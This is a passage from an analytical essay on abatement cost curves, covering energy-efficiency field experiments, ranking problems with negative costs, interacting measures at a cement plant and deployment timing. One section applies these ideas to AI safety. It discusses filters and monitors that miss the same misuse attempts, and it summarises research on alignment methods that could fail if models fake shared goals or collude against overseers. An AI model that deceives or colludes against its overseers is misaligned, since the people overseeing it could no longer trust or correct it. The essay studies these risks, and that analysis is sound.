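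Only 29% of American households rent and pay their own energy bills, so even if split incentives raised their consumption by several per cent, national residential energy use would rise by about 1%.

The evidence on what buyers know is mixed. In a national survey, over half of Americans misjudged the difference in fuel cost between their own car and their second choice by more than 40%, but some guessed too high and others too low. Nadel and Langer countered with a study in which people's estimates of the energy used and saved by 15 activities were too low by a factor of 2.8 on average. They also cited tests in which shoppers understood a star rating better than the official American label.

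Used-car prices offer a cleaner test of whether buyers undervalue fuel savings, because a car's hidden qualities stay the same while petrol prices change. When petrol prices rise, an economical three-year-old car should gain value relative to a less efficient one. Allcott and Wozny (2011) estimated that buyers value each dollar of future fuel savings at 72 cents, while Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2011) found little sign of undervaluation. Even the 72-cent estimate implies only about 5% more petrol consumption and a loss to drivers of about $1 billion a year.

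Allcott and Greenstone concluded that American fuel economy standards were stricter than such mistakes could justify. Nadel and Langer disputed all three papers behind that claim:

- Allcott and Wozny modelled standards as moving buyers between existing cars, but manufacturers mostly respond by adding technology to their cars.
- Fischer, Harrington and Parry (2007) found that tighter standards did make people better off if buyers look only three years ahead, and carmakers often say that this is how buyers behave.
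- Heutel (2011) ran a simulation whose cost estimates rested on two data points, and offered it only as an illustration.

They added that drivers can't buy efficient cars that nobody makes.

Krupnick and colleagues (2010) estimated the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide of efficiency standards in a proposed American climate bill. Allcott and Greenstone quoted their figure of $60, five times the $12 for the bill's emissions trading scheme. Nadel and Langer pointed out in response that the $60 figure used a discount rate of 20%, and that at 5% the same study's estimate for appliance standards was $7.

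Krupnick and colleagues had labelled the 20% case "no market failure". An analyst who uses a rate that high assumes that buyers have good reasons to refuse efficient appliances, which makes a standard that overrides them look expensive, while one who uses 5% assumes the buyers are mistaken. Either choice decides in advance whether there is an efficiency gap, and so determines the height of the bar. Inferring the rate from what people buy does not avoid this problem. Two older studies had found that buyers of air conditioners and heating systems acted as if they discounted the future at 15% to 25% a year, close to the rates credit cards charged. Nadel and Langer replied that a high implied rate only restates the gap, because it shows that people refuse efficient appliances but not why.

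Both sides agreed that randomised trials would help. The reply noted that Allcott and Greenstone had two under way and expressed hope that these trials would be less biased than the article.

### A free offer in Michigan

The federal Weatherization Assistance Program, which has improved more than 7 million homes since 1976, is a good place to test engineering estimates because it uses them to decide which work to fund. An auditor inspects the house and enters its details into a computer program, the National Energy Audit Tool, which predicts what each improvement will save. The programme is free to households and pays only for work predicted to save at least a dollar for every dollar spent, at a 3% discount rate.

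Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, studied about 30,000 Michigan households that appeared to qualify. They couldn't stop eligible families from applying, so they randomly chose a quarter of the households and hired a canvassing company to persuade them to apply. Its staff made nearly 7,000 home visits, over 9,000 personal phone calls and 23,500 recorded calls. They also held 2,720 follow-up appointments to help with the paperwork, and sometimes drove people to the agency's office. The other households could still apply but received no encouragement from the researchers.

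About 6% of the encouraged households ended up with a weatherized home, compared with fewer than 1% of the rest. The campaign cost more than $1,000 for each additional weatherized home, even though the work was free to households and worth about $5,000. Applicants had to provide utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the house and a social security card for everyone who lived there, and some waited more than a year. Fowlie and colleagues suspect that these burdens and low expectations of the benefits both put people off. Lack of awareness can explain little of the low uptake, since canvassers had told most of the households about the offer directly.

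The lottery also provided a way to measure the savings. Because chance decided who received encouragement, the two groups should have used the same amount of energy, apart from the effect of the additional weatherized homes. If the encouraged group used 1% less energy, and the work had reached an extra 5% of its homes, those homes must have cut their use by about 20% on average. The actual results were similar. Such homes would otherwise have used about 26,400 kilowatt-hours of gas and electricity a year, and they saved about 5,000. The software had predicted savings of 16,400, about 60% of their use.

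| Over 16 years, the average life of the improvements | Software's projection | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on energy bills per year | $653 | $232 |
| Annual return to the household, if it had paid for the work | 11.9% | −2.3% |
| Annual return to society | 3.1% | −7.8% |
| Cost per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, at a 3% discount rate | $38 | $201 |

The work cost an average of $4,585 per home. At a 6% discount rate the measured savings were worth $2,349, about half the cost. The researchers tried nine combinations of lifetime and discount rate, and the savings never covered more than about three-quarters of the cost.

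The last row of the table gives the height of the bar on an abatement cost curve, and the gap between $38 and $201 is the error in the estimate. The projected bar is above zero only because Fowlie and colleagues valued gas at its wholesale price, $3.73 per million British thermal units, instead of the $10.46 that households paid. They used the wholesale price to measure the cost to society, since much of a household's bill pays for pipes and wires. Those cost the same however little gas one family burns, and the company recovers the money from its other customers. At household prices, the projected savings of $653 a year would exceed the yearly cost of the work, about $365 at a 3% discount rate, and the measure would have a negative cost.

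These figures replace slightly different ones in the 2015 working paper, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram's *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, which put projected savings at about 2.5 times actual savings, the social return at −9.5% a year and the cost at $329 per tonne. The later version puts projected savings at more than three times actual savings, but the conclusion is the same.

The 20% estimate is imprecise because so few households took up the offer. Allowing for statistical error, the true figure could be from about 4% to 36%. A separate comparison of applicants who received the work with applicants who were still waiting gave a much narrower estimate of 8% to 10%, but the agencies had not chosen at random who received it. The experiment gave the more favourable result, and even the top of its range is well below the projection.

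### Where the missing savings went

The usual explanation for the shortfall is the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because it has become cheaper. Insulation makes warmth cheaper, so a family may turn up the heating. The measure then avoids fewer tonnes, which narrows its bar on the curve, but the extra comfort is worth something to the family. Earlier researchers often inferred rebound by assuming that the engineers' estimates were right and attributing the shortfall to behaviour, so they would have mistaken any software error for rebound.

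In early 2013, Fowlie and colleagues measured indoor temperatures on cold days. They tried to contact 6,400 households and took readings in 688 homes, about half of them weatherized. The weatherized homes were about 0.65°F warmer, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their thermostats were set about 0.6°F lower.

Even if the extra warmth was real, it was worth very little. Heating a weatherized house by one more degree cost about $1.67 a month in winter, compared with $2.17 in an untreated one. The family must value an extra 0.65 degrees at $1.09 a month or more, because it now pays that much for them, and at $1.41 or less, because it didn't buy them at the old price. The net gain is therefore at most 32 cents a month, or about $2 a year. Many households declined the survey, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment. But by the study's calculation, even a rise of 10 degrees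 would be worth less than $30 a year, far too little to make the investment worthwhile.

The researchers also considered other explanations for the shortfall. Three of the four most common jobs cost less than similar work in a Wisconsin programme, so overcharging wasn't the problem. The winters were colder than average, which should have increased the savings. The work was part of a hurried expansion funded by the 2009 economic stimulus, but contractors with more experience of the programme achieved no better results, judging by an imperfect measure of experience. The remaining explanation was the software, which had overestimated the homes' gas use by more than 25% before any work began. A program that overestimates how leaky a house is will also overestimate the savings from sealing it. Nobody in the industry was penalised when the savings failed to appear.

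Christensen, Francisco and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs*, used data from Illinois to break down the shortfall in energy savings by cause. They used machine learning to estimate what each home would have consumed without the work. Errors in the engineering models, mainly overestimates of the savings from insulating walls, accounted for up to 41% of the shortfall. Differences in workmanship accounted for 43%, and rebound for only 6%.

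The distinction matters when correcting a cost curve because better supervision might recover the savings lost to bad workmanship, but not those the models wrongly predicted for wall insulation. The Illinois result is also in some tension with the Michigan finding on contractors, although years in the programme are a poor measure of how carefully a crew insulates a wall.

Some defenders of weatherization, including Nadel and Langer, point to benefits other than lower energy bills. The Department of Energy's evaluation estimated that a typical job produced nearly $5,000 of benefit from fewer deaths. Fowlie and colleagues traced the figure to a survey question about whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too hot or too cold, and to a chain of assumptions linking the answers to deaths. They also noted that sealing homes had raised indoor radon and formaldehyde levels,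 which the department had not counted against the programme. Better comfort and resale value might still be worth something, and the experiment did not measure everything that residents gained.

### Paying customers in Wisconsin

The Michigan families were poor and paid nothing, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of ordinary homeowners. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* (Allcott and Greenstone, 2017) studied two programmes in Madison and Milwaukee that were open to households of any income. Homeowners booked a subsidised energy audit, then decided which of the recommended improvements to buy, also with a subsidy.

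The researchers sent promotional letters to 100,000 households and randomly varied the contents. An offer of $100 off the audit raised bookings by 32%. Six other variations, each designed to overcome a lack of information or a behavioural bias, made no measurable difference. This is evidence against inattention as an explanation, at least for the decision to book an audit.

After an audit, homeowners turned down 40% of the improvements that offered a return above 20% a year, and bought 36% of those that would lose them money. Allcott and Greenstone attribute this to hidden costs and benefits that vary widely between households. On average, people who had an audit would pay $330 for qualities of an improvement that don't appear on the bill, perhaps comfort or the satisfaction of polluting less. But the pattern would look much the same if people had ignored the figures in their audit reports.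 The letter experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, because it tested what brings people to an audit and not what they do after it.

The savings fell short here as well. The programmes' software predicted that the average audited household would save $153 a year, but the researchers estimated $89, or 58% of that. This estimate doesn't come from the randomized part of the study, so it is less reliable than the estimate of how households responded to the letters. The researchers considered the shortfall far too large to be rebound, and temporary weather patterns couldn't explain it either. Their earlier estimate of savings on natural gas alone, which Fowlie and colleagues cite, was 29% of the prediction.

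Overall, the programmes made society worse off by 18 cents for each dollar of subsidy. Allcott and Greenstone blamed this largely on subsidies that rewarded the share of a home's energy that an improvement saved. Saving a unit of one fuel can prevent far more damage than saving a unit of another. Their model predicts a gain of $2.53 per dollar if subsidies had matched the pollution avoided. Larger audit subsidies would have increased the loss, because people who got an audit only for the discount were much less likely to go on to buy improvements.

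### How far the results carry

Studies in Michigan, Wisconsin and Illinois provide unusually good evidence on one kind of measure, the improvement of existing homes in the American Midwest. None of them tested efficient cars, factory motors or new buildings, and none tested McKinsey's own numbers. Fowlie and colleagues argue that their result is relevant more widely because other auditors use the same or similar software, and because cold winters ought to favour insulation. Their experiment measures the effect on families who needed persuading to apply, and families who applied without help might have gained more or less.

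Results elsewhere are mostly similar. *Energy Efficiency Delivers Lower than Expected Savings*, a summary from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), draws on the household studies above and on research into schools, Mexican housing and a Mexican scheme to replace old appliances.

Multiplying every efficiency bar by 30% or 58% would be a mistake, because the errors differ between measures. In Michigan, gas savings were less than half the predicted percentage and electricity savings were about two-thirds of it, though the electricity estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In Illinois, the models were especially wrong about walls. Each measure therefore needs its own test to find the right correction. A company that says an AI safety measure pays for itself is making the same kind of claim and would need to test it in the same way.

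The Environmental Defense Fund's blog post *Don't write off energy efficiency* (2015) defended efficiency spending by arguing that it would still be cheaper than the alternatives even if its real costs were higher than people had thought. This may well be true of many utility programmes, given the price of electricity from new power stations, but not of the Michigan retrofits as a climate measure. They cost $201 a tonne, more than five times the $38 that the US government then estimated as the damage from a tonne.

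### Two assumptions from 2007

The household studies tested estimates of savings. The 2007 curve also relied on estimates of what technologies would cost by 2030, and some of these were wrong in the opposite direction.

The 2007 estimate of €20 to €30 a tonne for carbon capture was optimistic. McKinsey's 2010 chart had a higher cost limit that included the known forms of carbon capture, which implies that some of them cost at least €60 a tonne.

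At that price, the 3.1 gigatonnes that the 2007 curve attributed to carbon capture in the power sector would have fallen outside its limit of €40 a tonne, leaving 23.6 gigatonnes. The consultants' middle target needed 26, so meeting it would have required measures costing more than €40 a tonne. An error in one bar of the curve would therefore have raised the price of meeting the whole target.

The published chart was too pessimistic about solar power. It had no bar for solar, which has since become cheap with the help of the subsidies that Hallegatte describes. A household that bought solar panels in 2007 paid a great deal for each tonne it avoided, but its order also helped manufacturers learn to make the next panels more cheaply. The height of a bar leaves out this benefit because it counts only the tonnes that the household's own panels avoid.

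## Theory of ranking: negative costs and measures that interact

An abatement cost curve could put measures in the wrong order even if its estimates were perfect. Sorting by cost per tonne fails for measures that save money, because if two measures save the same amount, the one that abates more has a less negative cost per tonne and so ranks lower. Sorting also fails for measures that change one another's effects, because the width of each bar then depends on which other measures are adopted. The field experiments cast doubt on whether some negative costs are real, but the sorting would still fail if all of them were.

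### How a smaller cut comes to rank higher

Taylor (2012), in *The ranking of negative-cost emissions reduction measures*, imagines two houses that are identical except that one has gas heating and the other electric. Insulation costs the same to install in both and saves the same amount of heat. To isolate the effect of emissions, he assumes that gas and electricity cost the same. Based on figures from a British study he co-wrote in 2007, insulating either house then earns £15.41 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy saved, after installation costs.

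Saving a MWh avoids 51.8 kg of carbon in the gas home and 124.1 kg in the electric one, so the electric home is plainly the better choice. But the standard formula divides cost by tonnes:

- gas home: −£15.41 ÷ 0.0518 tonnes = −£297 a tonne
- electric home: −£15.41 ÷ 0.1241 tonnes = −£124 a tonne

These are tonnes of carbon, each of which makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The gas home has the lower cost per tonne because the same profit is spread over fewer tonnes, so it is further left on the curve and ranks higher. Taylor adds a third house whose heating costs the same but causes almost no emissions. Insulating it would rank ahead of insulating either of the others, although it would do almost nothing for the climate.

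The formula works when costs are positive. If insulation lost £15.41 per MWh, the electric home would score £124 and the gas home £297, so the electric home would rightly come first.

In practice, fuel prices often hide the fault. Electricity in Britain cost about four times as much as gas at the time but caused only a little over twice the emissions. At the real prices, the electric home scores −£241 and the gas home −£26, which is the right order. Many measures on a typical curve also save the same fuel. Measures that save electricity all avoid the same emissions per MWh, so sorting them by cost per tonne gives the same order as sorting them by profit.

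Taylor still found what looks like an error on a curve that McKinsey drew for the Confederation of British Industry in 2007. The curve ranked improvements to the structure of buildings, at about −€140 a tonne of carbon dioxide, ahead of better lighting, at about −€115. Taylor estimated that lighting earned more per MWh (€62 against €51) and avoided more emissions. He had to read the costs off the printed chart and guess the mix of heating fuels, but his guess favoured McKinsey's order.

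### Why no other score works

Taylor then asked whether a better formula could replace cost per tonne. Let c be a measure's cost per MWh saved and g the emissions it avoids per MWh, with a lower score meaning a better measure. He sets two requirements:

- The score must improve whenever the cost falls or the avoided emissions rise.
- Nobody should have grounds to dispute a tie.

Taylor tests the requirement about ties by imagining an investor who cares only about money and an environmentalist who cares only about emissions. If the score were c times g, a measure that earns £40 and avoids 50 kg would tie with one that earns £20 and avoids 100 kg, but the investor would prefer the first and the environmentalist the second. He concludes that tied measures must have the same ratio of cost to emissions avoided. The score must therefore depend only on that ratio, so M = f(s), where s = c ÷ g.

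The requirement about improvement concerns how the score changes with each input:

∂M/∂c = f′(s) ÷ g

∂M/∂g = −f′(s) × c ÷ g²

The score has to rise with cost, and g is always positive, so f′(s) must be positive. The sign of the lower expression then depends on c. Avoiding more emissions lowers the score when c is positive, as it should, but raises it when c is negative, which makes the measure look worse. No function of the ratio can therefore meet both requirements for measures that make money.

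A made-up example shows the same thing without calculus. One measure earns £10 and avoids 5 kg, and another earns £20 and avoids 10 kg. Both earn £2 per kg avoided, so any score based on that ratio must tie them, although the investor and the environmentalist would both choose the second.

The requirement about ties is the easier one to reject. A planner who puts a price P on each tonne can score measures by c − P × g, which always improves when cost falls or avoided emissions rise. Taylor rejects this formula because investors and environmentalists are unlikely to agree on P, and because the price might be volatile. But governments already set such prices. *A marginal abatement cost curve for material efficiency accounting for uncertainty* (Dunant, Skelton and colleagues, 2019) uses the British government's figure for appraising policies, £79 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2030. The proof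 therefore leaves a way to rank profitable measures, but someone must first decide what a tonne is worth, which cost per tonne had seemed to make unnecessary.

### Does the order matter below zero?

If profitable measures don't affect one another, a planner with enough money and staff should take all of them, in any order. The ranking matters when something prevents that, such as a limited budget or two measures that need the same roof space.

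Tim Jackson, who drew the British curves of 1991, defended his ranking on different grounds. Max Wallis had pointed out the fault in 1992, twenty years before Taylor, in a wider argument about which technologies were best. According to Levihn, Jackson replied that to reach a given target, a planner who follows the ranking has to invest more in the measures that save the most money, and so saves more overall.

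An example from Levihn shows when that is true. A firm has three options. The large one earns 15 and avoids 10 units of emissions, the medium one earns 10 and avoids 5, and the small one earns 10 and avoids 1. Their costs per unit are −1.5, −2 and −10, so the small option ranks first and the large one last. If the firm wants to avoid exactly 5 units, the ranking gives the most profitable plan, which is to take the small option and four-fifths of the medium one and earn 18. But all three options together would earn 35 and avoid 16 units. Jackson's defence therefore holds only for a planner who would refuse to exceed the target even at a profit.

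### Ranking by dominance

Taylor's own solution does not use a score. One measure dominates another if it is at least as good on both money and emissions and better on at least one of them. The analyst ranks every measure that no other measure dominates joint first. She then removes these from the list, ranks the undominated measures among the rest joint second, and repeats until none are left.

Taylor applied the method to 14 profitable measures, including four variants of home insulation that he added to test it. Six of the 14 show how the order changes.

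| Measure | Profit (£ per MWh) | Carbon avoided (kg per MWh) | Cost (£ per tonne of carbon) | Rank by cost per tonne | Rank by dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing compressed air leaks | 32.43 | 124.1 | −261 | 6 | 4 |
| No new electric heating | 21.83 | 72.3 | −302 | 4 | 6= |
| Lighting outside homes | 17.21 | 124.1 | −139 | 8 | 6= |
| Insulation, gas home | 15.41 | 51.8 | −297 | 5 | 9= |
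| Insulation, electric home | 15.41 | 124.1 | −124 | 9 | 8 |
| Efficient motors | 12.92 | 124.1 | −104 | 10 | 9= |

The electric home now ranks above the gas home, but the correction leaves some measures tied. For example, avoiding new electric heating earns more than lighting but avoids less carbon, so neither dominates the other. Putting a price on carbon breaks the tie. By the formula that Taylor rejected, lighting ranks higher once a tonne of carbon is worth more than about £89. That is £24 a tonne of carbon dioxide, well below the British government's figure of £79.

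Taylor also notes that ranking by dominance can disagree with ranking by cost per tonne for measures with positive costs, where cost per tonne is correct. He therefore suggests separate charts for profitable and unprofitable measures. He adds that a small change in an assumption can then move a measure from one chart to the other, which makes the results before and after the change hard to compare.

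Levihn has two objections. The first is that the investor pays for the measure and the environmentalist doesn't, so in a company a tie between their points of view isn't really a tie. The more serious one is that dominance requires the analyst to know each measure's cost and the emissions it avoids before choosing any of them. In an energy system those numbers depend on what else is in place, as with Hallegatte's heat pump. Meier's procedure of recalculating after each choice could handle this, but the analyst has to know which measure comes next, and a tie leaves that undecided.

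Levihn would keep Meier's procedure but have the analyst pick the measure with the lowest total cost each time, until the emissions target is met. The analyst repeats this for each scenario of energy prices and climate policy, because a change in either can alter the order.

When measures are sorted by total cost, a measure's rank depends on how the analyst draws its boundaries. A national insulation programme might rank first as a single measure but last if it is split into fifty regional ones covering the same houses. Size also explains why the two critics disagree about lighting. Taylor compares measures per MWh and thinks McKinsey's British curve ranked lighting too low. Levihn compares whole measures and thinks McKinsey's 2010 global curve ranked LED lighting too high, because plug-in hybrid cars and efficient factories would save more money and avoid more emissions in total.

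Choosing one measure at a time can also miss a pair that is valuable only in combination. Levihn partly allows for this, advising analysts to include measures that do little for emissions themselves, or even raise them slightly, if they make other measures work much better. But analysts have no way to find such measures by looking only one step ahead, and the alternative is to compare whole combinations.

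### Nine measures at a cement plant

Glenk and colleagues did this for a typical European cement plant that emits 832,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Cement makers heat limestone to produce clinker, which they grind into cement. About two-thirds of the emissions come from the chemical reaction in the limestone and the rest from the fuel. The study covers nine measures:

- grinding the clinker more finely, so that limestone can replace some of it
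- burning more biomass in place of fossil fuel
- replacing some of the limestone with recycled concrete
- replacing some of the clinker with calcined clays
- replacing some of the clinker with carbonated fines, made from old concrete
- four ways of capturing carbon dioxide: a new type of kiln called LEILAC, which captures emissions from the limestone but not from the fuel, and three systems (calcium looping, oxyfuel and amine scrubbing) that each capture 92.5% of both

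These measures interact strongly. Replacing a quarter of the clinker with calcined clays would avoid about 208,000 tonnes of CO2 a year at an unaltered plant. At a plant with calcium looping, it would avoid only about 15,600 tonnes, because the system would already capture most of the CO2 that the clays prevent. There, the clays would mainly cut transport and storage costs. The company would have about 192,000 fewer tonnes to handle at €80 a tonne, saving it about €15 million a year. A single bar with one height and one width can't describe the clays in both situations.

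A company that can adopt or reject each of nine measures has 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations. Glenk and colleagues exclude the quarter that use clays and carbonated fines together, because engineers worry about the strength of the resulting cement. For the rest, they calculate total emissions and the total cost over 30 years, using formulas that include the interactions between measures. They then keep each combination that no other beats on both cost and emissions, which leaves 18. This applies Taylor's dominance test to whole combinations of measures. Levihn's objection no longer applies, because the analyst accounts for the interactions before comparing the combinations.

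### Why the new curve doesn't rise steadily

Glenk and colleagues calculate marginal cost by putting the 18 plans in order of emissions and dividing the extra cost of each step by the extra tonnes it avoids. The resulting curve rises and falls, whereas a conventional curve can only rise. Several steps cost only about €5 a tonne but lie among much more expensive ones, and the curve spikes where one plan costs noticeably more than its neighbour but avoids only slightly more emissions.

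The invented measures B and C from the three-measure example can produce the same pattern if a buyer must buy each one in full or not at all.

| Plan | Tonnes avoided | Total cost | Extra cost per extra tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | €100 | €20 |
| C | 6 | €300 | €200 |
| B and C | 11 | €400 | €20 |

All three plans are efficient, since none beats another on both cost and tonnes. But moving from B to C drops a cheap measure and costs €200 more for one extra tonne. Adding B back then avoids another five tonnes at €20 each. The cement plant's €5 steps arise in a similar way. Biomass is cheap, but the cheapest plan that cuts emissions by 67% leaves it out because the other measures are enough. Adding it then cuts emissions a little more at low cost.

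The spikes do not appear under a carbon price. A firm facing a tax still takes B first and adds C once the tax passes €50 a tonne, so no tax would make it choose C alone. For the same reason, only nine of the cement plant's 18 efficient plans are ever the best response to a carbon price. The other nine matter only to a company or government that has set a fixed target in tonnes.

B and C don't interact, so a jagged curve is not in itself evidence of interaction. Glenk and colleagues attribute the shape to interaction in their introduction, but a two-measure case later in their paper also shows that independent measures can produce it. They also prove that when measures are independent and the analyst keeps only the plans that some carbon price would bring about, the conventional curve returns, with one step for each measure. This result no longer holds when measures interact. At the cement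 plant, for example, measures drop out as the carbon price rises.

| Carbon price (€ a tonne) | Emissions left | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | Grinds more finely, which pays for itself |
| 85 (the European average in 2023) | 66% | Also uses biomass, recycled concrete and calcined clays |
| 126 | 22% | Replaces the clays with carbonated fines and installs the LEILAC kiln |
| 141 | 4% | Installs calcium looping instead of LEILAC |
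| 1,249 | 0.3% | Adds oxyfuel |

A planner working from left to right along a conventional curve never removes a measure once she has taken it. Here she would buy a LEILAC kiln at a carbon price of €126 and regret it at €141. The model assumes that the company chooses its whole plan once, so it doesn't show how to time investments to avoid that mistake.

These results depend on the accuracy of 2022 industry estimates. In the main calculation, amine scrubbing is never worth buying, but Heidelberg Materials, one of the world's largest cement makers, recently chose it for the first cement plant with industrial-scale carbon capture. Glenk and colleagues calculate that if calcium looping and oxyfuel were unavailable, the deepest emissions cuts that amine scrubbing could still achieve would cost 22% to 31% more.

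Few analysts have formulas for every combination of measures, and some use a simpler method. Dunant and colleagues built a curve for British steel use that lets companies adopt measures in parallel and accounts for how the measures interact. Their four measures, which include reusing steel beams and choosing smaller cars, could together cut steel demand and the associated emissions by about 12%. Only 17% of that potential was cost-effective at £79 a tonne when they counted only emissions from making steel, but 60% was when they also counted savings during the products' use, such as the fuel saved by lighter cars.

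### Two safeguards against AI incidents

Both faults also affect rankings of AI safety measures. Some safety measures may pay for themselves. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, for example, observe that training a model on people's ratings of its answers is commercially valuable because it also makes the model more helpful. Suppose two training methods each earn a developer $1 million a year, and one prevents 10 incidents while the other prevents 100. Their costs per incident prevented are −$100,000 and −$10,000, so the method that prevents 10 incidents ranks higher.

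Interaction between measures is likely to cause more trouble. Suppose that 100 attempts to misuse a model would succeed in a year if the developer did nothing. Two safeguards, such as a filter on users' requests and a monitor that checks the model's answers, cost $900,000 each, and either would stop 90 of the attempts by itself. An analyst who assesses them separately gives each a bar 90 attempts wide and $10,000 per attempt high. The two bars then add up to 180 attempts stopped, although only 100 would have succeeded.

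The true total depends on which cases each safeguard misses. If the failures are independent, the monitor catches 90% of the 10 attempts that get past the filter, and one succeeds. If both safeguards miss the same cases, the monitor adds nothing and all 10 succeed. In an intermediate case, five attempts use a trick that defeats both safeguards, and each safeguard misses another five of the remaining 95 by chance. About 5.3 attempts then succeed.

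| How the safeguards fail | Stopped by the safeguard counted first | Added by the other | Incidents left | Cost per incident for the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 90 | 9 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Half of each one's failures have a shared cause | 90 | 4.7 | 5.3 | $190,000 |
| On the same cases | 90 | 0 | 10 | No incidents stopped |

Whichever safeguard the analyst counts first is credited with stopping 90 incidents. The difference in credit comes entirely from the order of the calculation, not from the filter or the monitor themselves. The analyst could average the two orders, which credits each safeguard with 49.5 incidents when their failures are independent. That might be a fair way to share the credit, but it doesn't tell a developer how many incidents the first safeguard would stop (90), or how many more would get through if one of two running safeguards were removed (9).

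A weaker safeguard can therefore be the better purchase. A developer that already has the filter gains nothing from a monitor that stops 90 of 100 attempts but misses the same ten as the filter. A check that stops only half of all attempts, independently of the filter, would stop five of those ten.

Shared failures seem to be common among safeguards that are AI models. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that AI judges screening the actions of other AI systems tended to miss the same cases, whereas a judge and a simple rule-based filter failed almost independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Improving two AI safeguards could therefore widen the bar each has when measured alone, while also increasing the overlap between them.

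The order in which developers apply measures to a model can also change the result itself, not just how much credit each measure gets. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) proposes testing this by applying two changes to a model in both orders and measuring how much the results differ. A cost curve cannot represent this difference because it assumes that order affects only when each measure happens.

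### Do alignment methods share failure modes?

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, address the same question for alignment methods, ways of building or training an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm. Many developers now plan to use several imperfect methods at once, which safety engineers call defence in depth. In Dung and Mai's example, ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If the failures coincided perfectly, all ten would fail in 10% of cases, ten times as often as a single method that fails 1% of the time.

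They then judge seven methods against seven conditions that could cause a method to fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay the alignment tax, the extra cost, delay or lost performance they accept to make a system safer.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another against their overseers.
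- Training on something narrow and harmful, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer | 5 |
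| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
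| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and the results train a stronger one | 2 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six weaknesses, including all five weaknesses of human feedback. On this analysis, a developer that uses all three methods has no protection against any condition that defeats human feedback. All three also have a low alignment tax, so developers are most likely to use them. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from a high tax, which Dung and Mai doubt private developers will accept. They see most promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness the two share is that good behaviour may not carry over to new situations.

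On a cost curve, the alignment tax is separate from the other six conditions because it adds to a measure's cost, shown by the height of its bar, while the others reduce what the measure achieves, shown by the bar's width. Combining methods can make up for a weakness in one of them, but not for a cost that nobody will accept.

The analysis gives good reasons to suspect that some methods will fail together, and it identifies which conditions researchers should test. It can't show how wide the second bar should be, because Dung and Mai count a condition against a method if it creates a "non-negligible" chance of failure, which could mean 2% or 90%. The number of shared marks therefore doesn't show how likely two methods are to fail together. Two methods with the same six marks might rarely do so if the conditions are unlikely, and two that share a single mark might nearly always do so if that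 condition is almost certain to arise.

Some of the marks are also debatable. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from both deception and collusion in their table, but write in the text that AIs working on separate parts of a task may be prone to both. They describe the analysis as exploratory and expect evidence to change it. They also leave out evaluations, monitoring and governance, so the paper doesn't show whether an external audit would catch what a training method misses. An audit might add more than another training method would, because it can detect faults without relying on the same training process, but that needs testing.

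Glenk and colleagues could compare hundreds of cement plans because chemistry and engineering gave them a formula for each interaction. No comparable formulas exist for the seven alignment methods, which make 128 combinations. Some of these are also infeasible. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fit easily into how developers already build models, but Scientist AI would need a different kind of training from the start. Researchers would have to build and test the combinations one by one, beginning with the 21 pairs. In 2025, Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art system trained with either debate or iterated amplification.

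## Theory of timing: why the cheapest measure need not come first

*Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) gives a mathematical version of Hallegatte's example of building renovation, which a country can't leave until last. It describes each measure by the fastest rate at which it can grow, as well as by its cost and potential. When these growth limits are included, the least expensive plan sometimes begins with the most expensive measure.

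### Two measures and a speed limit

Without abatement, their imaginary economy would emit 5 gigatonnes a year from 2000 to 2050. A planner can use two measures, which they call "cheap" and "deep". In the car industry, the cheap measure might be more efficient petrol engines and the deep one a switch to electricity or hydrogen.

| | Cheap | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Abatement cost ($ a tonne) | 30 | 60 |
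| Full potential (gigatonnes a year) | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Fastest growth (gigatonnes a year, added each year) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Time to reach full potential | 25 years | 70 years |

The numbers are illustrative. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte had no reliable data on how long real measures take, so the dates below show how the reasoning works and are not evidence of when any country should act.

If a(t) is what a measure abates in year t, A its full potential and v its fastest growth, two limits apply:

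a(t) ≤ A

a(t) ≤ a(t − 1) + v

The planner pays for each tonne in the year she avoids it and minimises the total cost, discounted at 5% a year. Discounting gives her a reason to delay everything, but the speed limit prevents this. The limit represents shortages of trained workers and factories, slow permits, equipment that lasts for decades, and research that has to come first. Spending more doesn't raise it. A government can train more workers, but that is a separate measure and also takes time.

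### Working back from 2050

Suppose the target is a 75% cut in 2050, or 3.75 gigatonnes of abatement in that year. Cheap can supply 1.5 of them and needs 25 years to get there, so it starts in 2026. Deep has to supply the other 2.25. At 0.05 a year that takes 45 years, so it starts in 2006, 20 years before Cheap, even though Cheap costs half as much. Without a limit on how fast each measure can be deployed, the planner would wait until 2050 and do all the abatement then.

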